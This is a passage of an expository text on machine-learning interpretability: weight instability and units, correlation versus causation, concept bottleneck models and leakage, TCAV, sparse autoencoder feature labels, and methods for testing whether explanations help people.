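Weights are also hard to interpret when several features are strongly correlated. Sharma and colleagues, who require weights to be stable across samples and to make physical sense, tested this on two physics datasets using linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The first task was to predict the temperature below which each of 21,263 superconductors loses its electrical resistance, using 81 features such as averages and ranges of atomic mass and radius. The second was to predict how far each of 40,000 particles in a simulated glass-forming liquid would move, using 60 features that describe the particle's surroundings.

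They first trained the models on ten examples per feature, a realistic amount for many applications, and repeated this on 500 resampled datasets. The variation in the weights was often at least as large as the average weights. With 200 examples per feature, the weights became much more stable, and the models explained about 74% of the variation in the target in both the training data and new data. Yet similar features, such as the two averages of atomic mass, still had weights of opposite sign, which did not make physical sense.

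We can see why by working through a case with two features. Suppose both are standardised and have a correlation of 0.95 with each other. Three samples give slightly different correlations with the target:

| Correlations with the target | Weights | Prediction when both features equal 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.40 | 1.23 and −0.77 | 0.46 |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.23 and 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 0.40 and 0.50 | −0.77 and 1.23 | 0.46 |

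The features nearly always rise and fall together, so the models make similar predictions for most cases. But the training procedure turns a small difference in how the features relate to the target into a large difference between their weights.

Statisticians check for this problem with the variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − R²). Here R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features can predict. In the two-feature case the factor is 1 / (1 − 0.95²), or about 10, which is the usual threshold for concern. In the superconductor data, one average of atomic radius had a factor of about 10,000 and one of the largest weights.

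Sharma and colleagues then tried Ridge regression, which penalises large weights. A moderate penalty made the weights more stable and removed most of the conflicting signs. But they caution that the pattern of weights can change drastically with the size of the penalty even when accuracy hardly changes, so we can't use accuracy to decide which pattern to believe. They conclude that physicists should instead select a smaller set of features, but leave open how best to select them.

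Their demand for physical sense may sometimes be too strict. They expect physically similar features to have weights of the same sign. The factory's two thermometers measure the same kind of quantity and have strongly correlated readings, but their correct weights are 1 and −1. The opposite signs in the superconductor data may also have a physical reason. The more unequal a set of masses is, the more its ordinary average exceeds its geometric mean, so the two weights together may partly measure this inequality. An unexpected sign is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the weight is meaningless.

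### The units of weights and attributions

The size of a weight depends on the unit of its feature. The risk classifier adds 0.08 to the score per year of age, which is the same as 0.8 per decade or about 0.0002 per day. Age has a larger weight than blood pressure if pressure is measured in mmHg (0.08 against 0.03), but a smaller one if it is measured in kilopascals (0.08 against 0.225). The predictions are the same either way, so ranking the features by weight doesn't show which matters more.

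Standardising the features removes this dependence on units and gives weights of 0.8 for age and 0.6 for pressure. But these weights depend on how much each feature varies among the patients in the data. In a clinic where the patients' ages had a standard deviation of 3 years instead of 10, the same classifier would have a standardised weight of 0.24 for age.

In a feature attribution, the unit of the feature cancels out. For a patient ten years older than average, age contributes 0.8 whether it is measured in years (0.08 per year × 10 years) or decades (0.8 per decade × 1 decade). This contribution is in the unit of the model's output, which is log-odds for the risk classifier. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* uses a model that predicts the logarithm of a person's wage, so a contribution from years of education would be a change in log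 wage, not in years or dollars. An explanation can therefore list "age: 60 years" and still give its main result in a unit that few patients would understand.

Software can report contributions in probability instead, but SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* warns that this can considerably change a feature's apparent importance. Ten more years of age add the same amount to anyone's log-odds, but they hardly change a probability already close to 0 or 1. A feature that varies mostly among patients with such probabilities can therefore look important in log-odds but not in probability.

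A linear score can be explained in physical units by comparing its weights. Dividing the weight for age by the weight for blood pressure gives 0.08 / 0.03, or about 2.7 mmHg per year. A doctor could then tell a patient that being ten years older raises the score as much as an extra 27 mmHg of blood pressure. Counterfactual explanations, such as "below 120 mmHg, you would have been low risk", also avoid log-odds.

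### Used, associated or causal

Readers of an explanation often confuse three claims: that the classifier uses a feature, that the feature is associated with the class, and that the feature causes the class. Suppose every fault in the factory is a worn bearing, which no sensor measures.

| Quantity | Does the classifier use it? | Is it associated with faults? | Does it cause faults? |
|---|---|---|---|
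| Ambient temperature | Yes | No | No |
| Machine temperature | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bearing wear | No | Yes | Yes |

A correct counterfactual explanation could be that the detector would not have reported a fault if the machine had been cooler. But cooling the machine with a fan would stop the alarm without repairing the worn bearing. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about illness, where treating a symptom can change a classifier's output without affecting the condition that causes the symptom.

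Some attributions also credit features that a model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people, using age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. They left out body mass index, but Shapley values that take correlations into account still gave it some importance because it was correlated with features in the model. Such attributions can help auditors check whether a model is indirectly relying on something like race, but they would mislead anyone who wanted a list of the model's inputs.

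In the same model, higher blood pressure lowered the predicted risk of death. This is true of the model, but the weight reflects differences between people with the same age, income and waist size. It doesn't show that people with high blood pressure die less often overall, let alone that raising someone's blood pressure would help them live longer. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call mistaking attributions for causal effects a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

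Each claim needs different evidence. We can find out what a classifier uses by inspecting it, or by changing its inputs and seeing how the output responds. Testing for an association requires comparing how common the class is at different values of the feature. Causal claims require an experiment or good knowledge of how the data arose. In the child-welfare project, the weight for missing birth dates showed only that the model used their absence in its predictions. Past records could have shown whether families with missing dates were at lower risk, but even that would not have meant that deleting a parent's date of birth protects a child.

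## What if the features have no units, as with images and text?

A list of pixel weights explains very little, even though each pixel in a digital photograph measures a physical quantity, the light that fell on one spot of the camera's sensor. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and none keeps the same role from one image to the next, because the pixel that shows a bird's beak in one photograph may show sky in another. De Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*, add that a pixel explanation is as large as the image and can't show whether a person's age or sex influenced a decision. Words have no units, and although people can read them, a weight for "good" means little if the phrase is "not good".

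A unit is therefore not enough to make a feature useful in an explanation. A blood pressure reading is useful because doctors reason about blood pressure, and because an instrument determines what the number means independently of the classifier. Anything that replaces physical quantities should also be something people reason about, with a meaning that doesn't depend on the classifier. The usual candidate is a concept, a property people have a word for, such as "striped" or "bone spur".

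### Predicting named concepts first

A concept bottleneck model estimates concepts from the raw input, then predicts the class from those estimates alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one that grades arthritis in knee x-rays. One network estimates ten clinical concepts from the x-ray, including bone spurs and joint space narrowing. A smaller network then uses those ten numbers to predict the severity of the arthritis. Yin's star classifier has the same design, with physical quantities in place of concepts.

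Training requires x-rays that radiologists have labelled with both the concepts and the severity. Developers can train the two networks separately on these labels, or train the smaller network on the larger one's estimates. They can also train both together, so that the concept estimates can shift to improve the final prediction. Koh and colleagues compared these options on the x-rays and on photographs of 200 bird species, where the concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

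| Training | Typical error in arthritis grade (four-level scale) | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Concepts first, then the class from their estimates | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, but it added between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points of error on the birds.

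The design also lets people correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that estimate and get a new prediction. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests a version that uses a written caption as the bottleneck. Adding one concept to each caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on images from the 20 classes with the most errors. But the added concept was always the top-ranked one for the correct class, so it hinted at the answer. A user who didn't know the class might not have chosen it.

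Human labels take the place of measurements here, so the concepts are only as good as the labels. Koh and colleagues found the bird labels noisy and replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having black wings. A photograph could therefore be labelled with attributes it didn't show, and the concepts partly encoded the species.

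### When a score carries more than its name

A blood pressure monitor measures only pressure, but a network that estimates a concept receives the whole image. Its score can therefore carry information other than the concept, which researchers call leakage.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. Their model had to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but they removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The correct answer for both concepts was then always "no", which couldn't help with the task, so accuracy should have been 50%. It was 69%, even though they had trained the concept network without reference to odd and even.

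The extra information was in the exact scores. Suppose the score for "is a 4" is typically 0.03 for a 9 and 0.001 for a 0, because a 9 looks more like a 4. Both scores mean "no", but the next network can use the difference to guess the digit. Someone reading the model's weights would wrongly conclude that being a 4 was evidence about the digits in this dataset. Mahinpei and colleagues warn of the same mistake in medicine. A score called "increased tremors" may predict Parkinson's disease well in a model even if tremors are only weakly related to the disease in the data.

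Leakage can also make up for a missing concept. In another of their experiments, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. When those two have opposite signs, the answer depends on the third. A classifier given only the signs of those two can rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case at most 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The concept bottleneck model did so 99.9% of the time, so its two scores must have carried information about the third quantity.

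Rounding each score to "yes" or "no" removes much of this information. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry a lot of information about the data.

Parisini and Chakraborti (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed measures of leakage and found that they predict how models behave when people correct concepts. One measure is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the class than its true value does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports this measure for four designs, each trained once. It was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.108 for a probabilistic version. The lowest value, 0.002, belonged to a design that predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts. So a model can have almost no leakage because its concepts play no part in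 its decisions.

Most researchers regard leakage as a defect. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), for instance, says that it makes models less interpretable and harder to correct. However, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. If nobody has labelled "scales", a model restricted to the labelled concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles.

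Espinosa Zarlenga trained two models on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A strict model, which predicted the species from the concept scores alone, was right 47.6% of the time. A leaky model, which also used 500 unlabelled values, was right 73.3% of the time. The leaky model estimated the concepts almost as well as the strict one, and its accuracy still improved when people supplied the correct concepts. That improvement required a training step that penalised mistakes made when the concepts were correct. For a typical species, about 4.3 of the five largest weights were the same in both models, close to the 4.5 shared by two runs of the strict model.

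This is good evidence that people can correct a leaky model, but weaker evidence that they can understand it. The five largest weights can match while hundreds of smaller ones together have an important effect, and the leaky model's advantage came from unnamed values. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions if concepts are missing. But the strict model's predictions, right or wrong, follow from 22 named scores. A birdwatcher who only wants the right species should prefer the leaky model, while an auditor who needs to know everything that went into a decision has reason to prefer the strict one.

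### Testing a trained network for a concept

Concept bottleneck models need labelled concepts before training. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced concept activation vectors to test networks that other people have already trained. To find out whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, an analyst would:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. A few dozen may be enough.
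2. Run them all through the network and record the values in one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the values for striped things from the rest. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each zebra photograph, calculate whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra".
5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which it would. This share is the TCAV score.

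Suppose the layer has only two values and the vector for "striped" is (0.8, 0.6). For one photograph, the zebra score rises by 0.5 per unit of the first value and falls by 0.2 per unit of the second. A step towards "striped" then changes the zebra score at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28. The TCAV score is the fraction of photographs for which this rate is positive, so if 90 of 100 photographs have a positive rate, the TCAV score is 0.9. A rate of 0.001 counts the same as 0.28.

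Even a meaningless set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

This guards against chance results, but the name given to a vector can still be misleading. When Kim and colleagues made a vector for "CEO" and used it to rank pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because chief executives often wear suits. According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), a concept's score generally includes the contributions of other concepts that tend to occur with it. Scores can also shift substantially with small changes to the examples, and are often inconsistent between neighbouring layers. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues found in *Concept activation vectors* (2025) that the vectors can depend strongly on the largely arbitrary choice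 of images used as non-examples.

Some networks may not represent a concept as a single direction. When Koh and colleagues used linear classifiers to read bird attributes from an ordinary network, 9.3% of the readings were wrong, compared with about 3% in their concept bottleneck models.

A high TCAV score also doesn't show that a concept accounts for the network's decisions. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe a measure of whether a set of concepts is complete:

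completeness = (accuracy from the concepts alone − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

Suppose guessing is 50% accurate, the network is 90% accurate, and a classifier that sees only the concept scores is 70% accurate. Completeness is then (70 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 0.5. Leaving out a single concept can reduce completeness to 0. For example, suppose a network detects whether an odd number of ten independent properties is present, and each property is present half the time. A classifier given only nine of them can do no better than guessing.

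### Translating the input before explaining it

For an image, SHAP normally gives each pixel a contribution. De Mijolla and colleagues first use an encoder network to turn the image into a short list of features, and they use a decoder to turn such lists back into images. To measure what one feature contributes, the software combines some of the image's features with features from other images, decodes each mixture, and runs the classifier on the result. It then calculates Shapley values as usual.

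De Mijolla and colleagues tested their method on a simple classifier that counted white pixels in the top half of pictures of geometric shapes. The method correctly gave most of the credit to a shape's size and vertical position, and little to the kind of shape. It was less precise with a classifier that detected holes in handwritten digits, because the translation mixed up the thickness of a stroke with the size of a hole, so some of the credit for one could go to the other. They conclude that explanations are only as good as the chosen translation.

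The translated features can be measurable quantities instead of words. Another test used spatial frequency, the number of times brightness rises and falls per pixel. An alteration almost invisible to people made one classifier mistake a horse for a ship. The explanation showed that this classifier relied on very fine patterns, while a classifier that resisted the alteration relied on large-scale structure. Measurable quantities can thus help explain an image classifier, provided they describe something larger than a pixel.

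Features such as "smiling" or "wearing earrings" are much harder to translate back into an image, because countless faces fit the same description. In *Latent SHAP*, Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that only needs to translate images into features. It estimates what a classifier would output for a given list of features by averaging its outputs for other inputs, giving the most weight to those with similar features. One of their examples is a classifier that rates faces as attractive or not.

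Anything missing from the list of attributes can distort this average. Suppose the classifier responds to good lighting, which isn't on the list, and smiling people tend to appear in better-lit photographs. The average output for smiling faces will then be higher, and the method will wrongly attribute the lighting's effect to smiling. Running the classifier on the same face with only the smile changed would reveal the mistake, but the method never does this.

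Bitton and colleagues could measure the method's accuracy only in a simulation with a reversible translation. They used principal component analysis, which produces mixed features like the u and v of the rotated risk classifier. The simulation tests how well the method approximates Shapley values, but not whether people can understand the results. For the faces, they had no correct explanation to compare with, so they could only judge the results qualitatively.

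### Labels for features inside a network

Instead of choosing concepts in advance, researchers can look for features inside a network and name them afterwards. But they mean different things by "feature". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causality in interpretability research, list four:

- a single unit of the network
- a direction in a layer's values, such as a concept activation vector
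- an element that a sparse autoencoder has learned
- a component of a circuit, meaning a part of the network that helps produce a particular behaviour

In the related field of causal representation learning, "feature" can also mean a real-world factor that produced the data, whether or not any network represents it.

Single units are hard to name because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate these. It learns to rebuild a layer's values from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. With the main settings in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), a layer of 1,000 values would get 64,000 features, with 32 active at a time.

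There are too many features to name by hand, so researchers usually collect the pieces of text that activate a feature most strongly and have a language model describe what the pieces have in common. One label in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) is for words about positions in American football, specifically the tight end.

Researchers score a label in several ways. In simulation, a language model uses the label to predict how strongly the feature responds to each word, and the score is the correlation with the actual responses. In detection, the model uses the label to pick out the texts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the words marked in a text fit the label. Given the football label, for example, it should accept "tight end" but not "about".

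Sparse autoencoder features often do well by these standards. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, a study of how language models recall facts, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that the features' simulation scores averaged about 0.6, roughly four times the average for single units. Removing the active features also reduced the probability of the correct answer by about 85%, nearly twice the effect of removing the relevant units. This suggests that the features together had a causal role in recalling facts.

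But a high label score alone can't establish that. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, erasing everything the models had learned. In many cases, the labels for these models' features scored about as well as those for the trained models' features. Many features of the random models responded to a single word, which makes them easy to label. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, but the usual scores did not reflect this difference.

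Labels based on where a feature is active can also be wrong about what activates it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a feature in an image network that one might label "open mouth". The feature also required eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better description.

Even an accurate label describes only when a feature is active. To find out whether the network uses the feature, researchers have to change it and measure the effect. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this with a classifier of aircraft types. Blurring the parts of an image where selected features were active weakened the evidence for the predicted class more than blurring random parts did, so the features were good guides to the important parts of the image. Suppressing the features themselves had much smaller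 effects and never changed the final prediction, so no single feature decided the outcome. The network may still have used them, because other features may have carried the same information.

An edit that changes a network's answer can also mislead researchers about how the network normally works. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a case in which researchers change an answer by editing a network along one direction. Part of that direction tracks the concept but doesn't affect the output, and another part affects the output but is normally inactive. The edit connects the two, so it changes the answer through a route the network wouldn't otherwise have used. A feature's effect may also depend on the text, so *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) recommends comparing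 what a feature does across many contexts before giving it one role.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers about how models work internally and found that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported. They caution that this is partly because the field has not agreed on what its terms mean. "Encodes", for example, may mean only that a concept can be read from a layer, or it may mean that the model depends on that concept.

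Whether sparse autoencoder features help with classification depends on what they are compared with. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that text classifiers built on these features beat classifiers that used a network's original values for only the last word. In another study, the advantage shrank when the competing classifiers could also combine the original values from the whole text.

### Do explanations have to use existing words?

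All these methods explain models in words that people already know. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that this is a mistake, because people and machines divide up the world differently. In 2017, OpenAI found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think a new word would have been better, since it would remind researchers that the unit probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways they haven't discovered. Familiar words can indeed mislead researchers. Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, argue that people who look at feature contributions easily see what they expect, and propose stating a hypothesis about the model first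 and then testing whether the contributions fit it.

The best evidence that people can learn concepts from machines comes from chess. Hewitt and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which researchers extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues have themselves added new words to a language model without changing its other weights. One word stands for a required response length, and another for what the model itself treats as a good response.

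Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if people can always describe unfamiliar things by combining existing ones, because it would be awkward to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". They also argue that the gap between human and machine concepts will not close as models improve, since machines with superhuman abilities are likely to have more concepts that people lack.

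Hewitt and colleagues' argument supports new words for researchers who will use them often, but they acknowledge that a new word doesn't explain anything until people learn what it refers to. Learning the word is easier when it has a definition independent of the network. For example, a network led Faucett and colleagues to a polynomial for particle jets, which physicists can compute without the network. A word for whatever activates feature 4,017 has no such definition, and its meaning may change when someone retrains the network. A rejected loan applicant will probably read only one explanation, so it still needs to use familiar words.

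## How can one test whether people can use an explanation?

A loan applicant may recognise every word of an explanation and still not know what to do next. To test whether people can use an explanation, researchers have to decide what using it means and then measure that. The definitions of interpretability suggest different measurements. For Lipton's simulatability, researchers could time people as they work through a classifier's calculations. For Kim's definition, they would ask people to predict the classifier's output.

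### Three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests into three levels, according to how closely they resemble real use. Here is how each might look for the risk classifier:

| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users, doing the real task or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with and without explanations |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people, doing a simplified task | Volunteers predict which patients the classifier will call high risk |
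| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program counts the features in each explanation |

Tests on the real task give the strongest evidence, because they measure whether the explanation serves its purpose. They are also the hardest to arrange, since doctors have little time. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend including explanations written by people as a comparison, to see how much a good explanation could help. Simplified tasks are cheaper and allow more participants. They suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under time pressure.

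Tests without people make most sense once experiments have shown that what they measure matters to people. Counting the features in an explanation, for instance, is informative only if people do better with fewer of them. Researchers often skip those experiments. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) cite a count of more than 100 formal definitions of properties such as faithfulness, and a survey that found only about 20% of such work included tests with real users.

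### Predicting what the classifier will do

Two simplified tasks have become common. In forward simulation, a participant sees an input and predicts the classifier's output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input and its output, and predicts the output after a given change to the input. For example, the risk classifier puts a 60-year-old with a pressure of 150 mmHg in the high-risk class at a threshold of 0.5, and the participant predicts whether it would do the same if she were 45. It would not, because her score would fall from 0.9 to −0.3. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed asking people what change would produce a desired output, but predictions about a given change are easier to collect and mark.

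Either way, the explanation's contribution is the gain:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Accuracy here means how often a person correctly predicts the classifier's output, whether or not that output is itself correct. Suppose volunteers predict the risk classifier's output for 20 patients. They get 12 right (60%) without explanations and 15 right (75%) with them, a gain of 15 percentage points. The 75% alone would be weak evidence that the explanations helped, since anyone might guess that the classifier rates an 85-year-old with very high blood pressure as high risk.

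People can also score well by solving the classifier's task themselves. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, a doctor who always diagnoses correctly will match its output 90% of the time without knowing anything about how it works. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, prevented this by using equal numbers of cases that the classifier got right and wrong. The same doctor would then match only 50% of the outputs.

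An explanation can also distort the test by giving away the answer. Suppose each explanation in the invented study ends with the predicted probability, such as 0.71. The volunteers would get all 20 patients right, a gain of 40 points, but they might be no better at predicting the output for a patient whose explanation they hadn't seen. This happens in practice, because LIME explanations can include the predicted probability.

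Hase and Bansal therefore kept the explained cases separate from the test cases. Their forward test had four steps:

1. Participants study 16 cases with the classifier's outputs but no explanations.
2. They predict its outputs for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. They study the original 16 cases again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new cases again.

The gain is the improvement from step 2 to step 4. Hase and Bansal attribute any gain to the explanations alone, but studying the 16 cases a second time might also help. A control group that studied the cases twice without explanations would have shown how much.

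Separating the cases doesn't help when researchers want to know whether an explanation clarifies the decision it accompanies. Explanations written in sentences are especially likely to reveal that decision. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that explanations written by people revealed the answer about 85% of the time for common-sense questions, and about 97% of the time for questions about whether one sentence follows from another. They don't regard this as a flaw in the explanations, since a good reason often points to its conclusion, but it makes the gain in predictive accuracy hard to interpret.

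Their solution begins by checking whether an observer who sees only the explanation, without the input, can name the output. If so, they count the explanation as giving the answer away. They then calculate the gain separately for explanations that do and don't, and take the plain average of the two. With invented numbers for 100 cases:

| Does the explanation give away the answer? | Cases | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Gain |
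|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 60% | 95% | 35 points |
| No | 20 | 60% | 55% | −5 points |

The ordinary gain is 27 points because most of the cases are in the first row. The adjusted gain is (35 − 5) / 2, or 15 points. Half of the adjusted score still comes from explanations that give away the answer, so the two rows are worth reporting separately. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that very frequent leakage can overwhelm the adjustment. If 97% of 1,000 explanations give away the answer, the other 30 determine half of the score.

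### Predicting, catching errors, deciding and being satisfied

Someone can predict a classifier's outputs perfectly and still not know when it is wrong. Suppose a classifier is right in 75% of cases. A doctor who predicts its every output and always follows it will also be right in 75% of cases. To do better, she has to recognise some of its errors. If she corrected half of them and never overruled a correct output, she would be right in 87.5% of cases. A simulation test doesn't measure whether people can recognise errors, because predicting a wrong output scores the same as predicting a correct one.

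Satisfaction is easier to measure than any of these, since researchers only have to ask people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (whether people find it coherent and understandable) from its utility (whether it helps them reach a goal). An explanation can be plausible or useful without being faithful to the classifier.

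Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. They found no evidence that participants predicted outputs better after seeing explanations they had rated highly. For film reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points. There could be a modest relationship, but researchers have little reason to use ratings in place of a test.

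### Do easier tests predict better decisions?

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a prediction task with a decision task. Both tasks used the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated classifier that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of a meal's nutrients. The classifier was right 75% of the time.

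Each participant who received explanations saw two kinds, one for half of the questions and the other for the rest. One kind showed four photographs of meals that the classifier treated as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

In the prediction task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the classifier would decide. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw the classifier's recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations.

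| Measure | Predicting the classifier | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people trusted more | Photographs (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Explanation that most people preferred | Photographs (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Accuracy on the classifier's errors, with photographs | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy on the classifier's errors, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

A designer who relied on the prediction task would have found no difference in accuracy between the two kinds of explanation, and would have expected people to prefer the photographs. In the decision task, people preferred the ingredient lists but caught more of the classifier's errors with the photographs. For example, the classifier mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. The mistake was easy to see when the photographs of similar meals all showed fries. Buçinca and colleagues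 repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

They suspect the reason is mental effort. People who had to predict the classifier's output needed to study the explanations, so they liked the kind that took less thought. People making their own decisions could skip the explanation and follow the recommendation. In a smaller study that fits this account, 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which presumably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the photographs, as most people had in the prediction task.

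The experiments also measured whether explanations improved decisions. Accuracy was 46% without help, 68% with recommendations and 74% with recommendations and explanations. The gain from adding explanations is less certain than its reported p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the analysis treated all 2,016 answers as independent, although each person gave 24 of them. The explanations may have helped people use the classifier, but people with explanations still did no better than the classifier alone, since accepting every recommendation would have scored 75%.

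This result comes from one task and two kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show that prediction tasks are always misleading. The conditions also differed in other ways, since only the people predicting the classifier knew the true fat content. It does show that success on one measure may not carry over to another. Simulation, in which people predict the classifier's output, remains a direct test of interpretability in Kim's sense, but researchers who want explanations to improve diagnoses have to measure the diagnoses themselves.

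### Why some studies use aliens

People bring their own knowledge to any realistic task, which makes it hard to tell what they learned from the explanation. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, avoided this by asking participants to recommend meals and medicines to aliens. Participants had no prior knowledge of what an alien needs, so they had to get the answer from the rules in the explanation. Each question concerned a different alien, to stop people from carrying conclusions over between questions. An earlier paper on similar experiments, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), gives participants' prior medical knowledge as the reason for choosing aliens.

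Lage and colleagues varied one property of the rules at a time, such as their length or the number of newly defined terms. They asked people to predict a recommendation, to check one, and to say whether a change in an alien's condition would affect the recommendation. For each question they recorded accuracy, time and how easy people found the explanation to use. Nofshin and colleagues also used alien patients, with imaginary traits such as "glow". To keep people's trust in AI from affecting the results, they presented the explanations as advice from an alien researcher.

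This design works well for comparing forms of explanation, but it can't test the physical-meaning criterion. A doctor who reads "150 mmHg" knows that the pressure is high, what might have caused it and which drugs would lower it, but she knows none of this about a glow of 0.7. If familiar quantities make explanations more useful, this kind of knowledge is probably why, and the alien studies are designed to remove it. With alien traits for names, the original and rotated forms of the risk classifier might well turn out equally easy to use, but we couldn't infer that the same holds for doctors reading about real patients. Testing the criterion requires changing what the features mean to people while keeping the classifier the same.

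### Can software take the place of the participants?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to simulate the participants. Nofshin and colleagues used small decision trees, with at most two levels of conditions, that learned to do the same tasks as their human participants. The trees predicted 17 differences between kinds of explanation. The researchers then recruited 287 people, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks. Seven of the 17 differences held for these people and 13 held for the better-performing half, and none was reversed. The median group had only ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed real differences, and more of the trees' predictions may be correct.

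Large language models can read the same explanations as people, which makes them more obvious substitutes. But in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that these models can score well while making little use of the explanations. Their classifiers sorted texts, for example biographies by profession and film reviews as positive or negative. A language model saw 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predicted the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts. The classifier had been wrong on half of the texts, so always giving the true class would score 50%.

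Explanations based on concepts typically raised the scores of three of the four language models by one to three points. Highlighting important words or giving reasons in sentences helped less or not at all. The fourth model mostly did worse with explanations. Yet when the models saw only a description of the task and the class names, they scored above 70% on several datasets. They must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier simply by doing the task themselves.

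The clearest case was the film reviews, where the language models judged the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's outputs. Given only the task description and class names, every model named the true class more than 90% of the time. But the models matched the classifier's outputs only 45% to 53% of the time, whatever information they received. Explicitly telling a model to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

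As a result, good and bad explanations can score the same. One method explained the class "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S.", "dentistry" and "teeth", while another used "scholarship", "Ph.D." and "professor". Both scored 71.2% on a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons. Poché and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the language models ignored the explanations. Some explanations may have contained little useful information.

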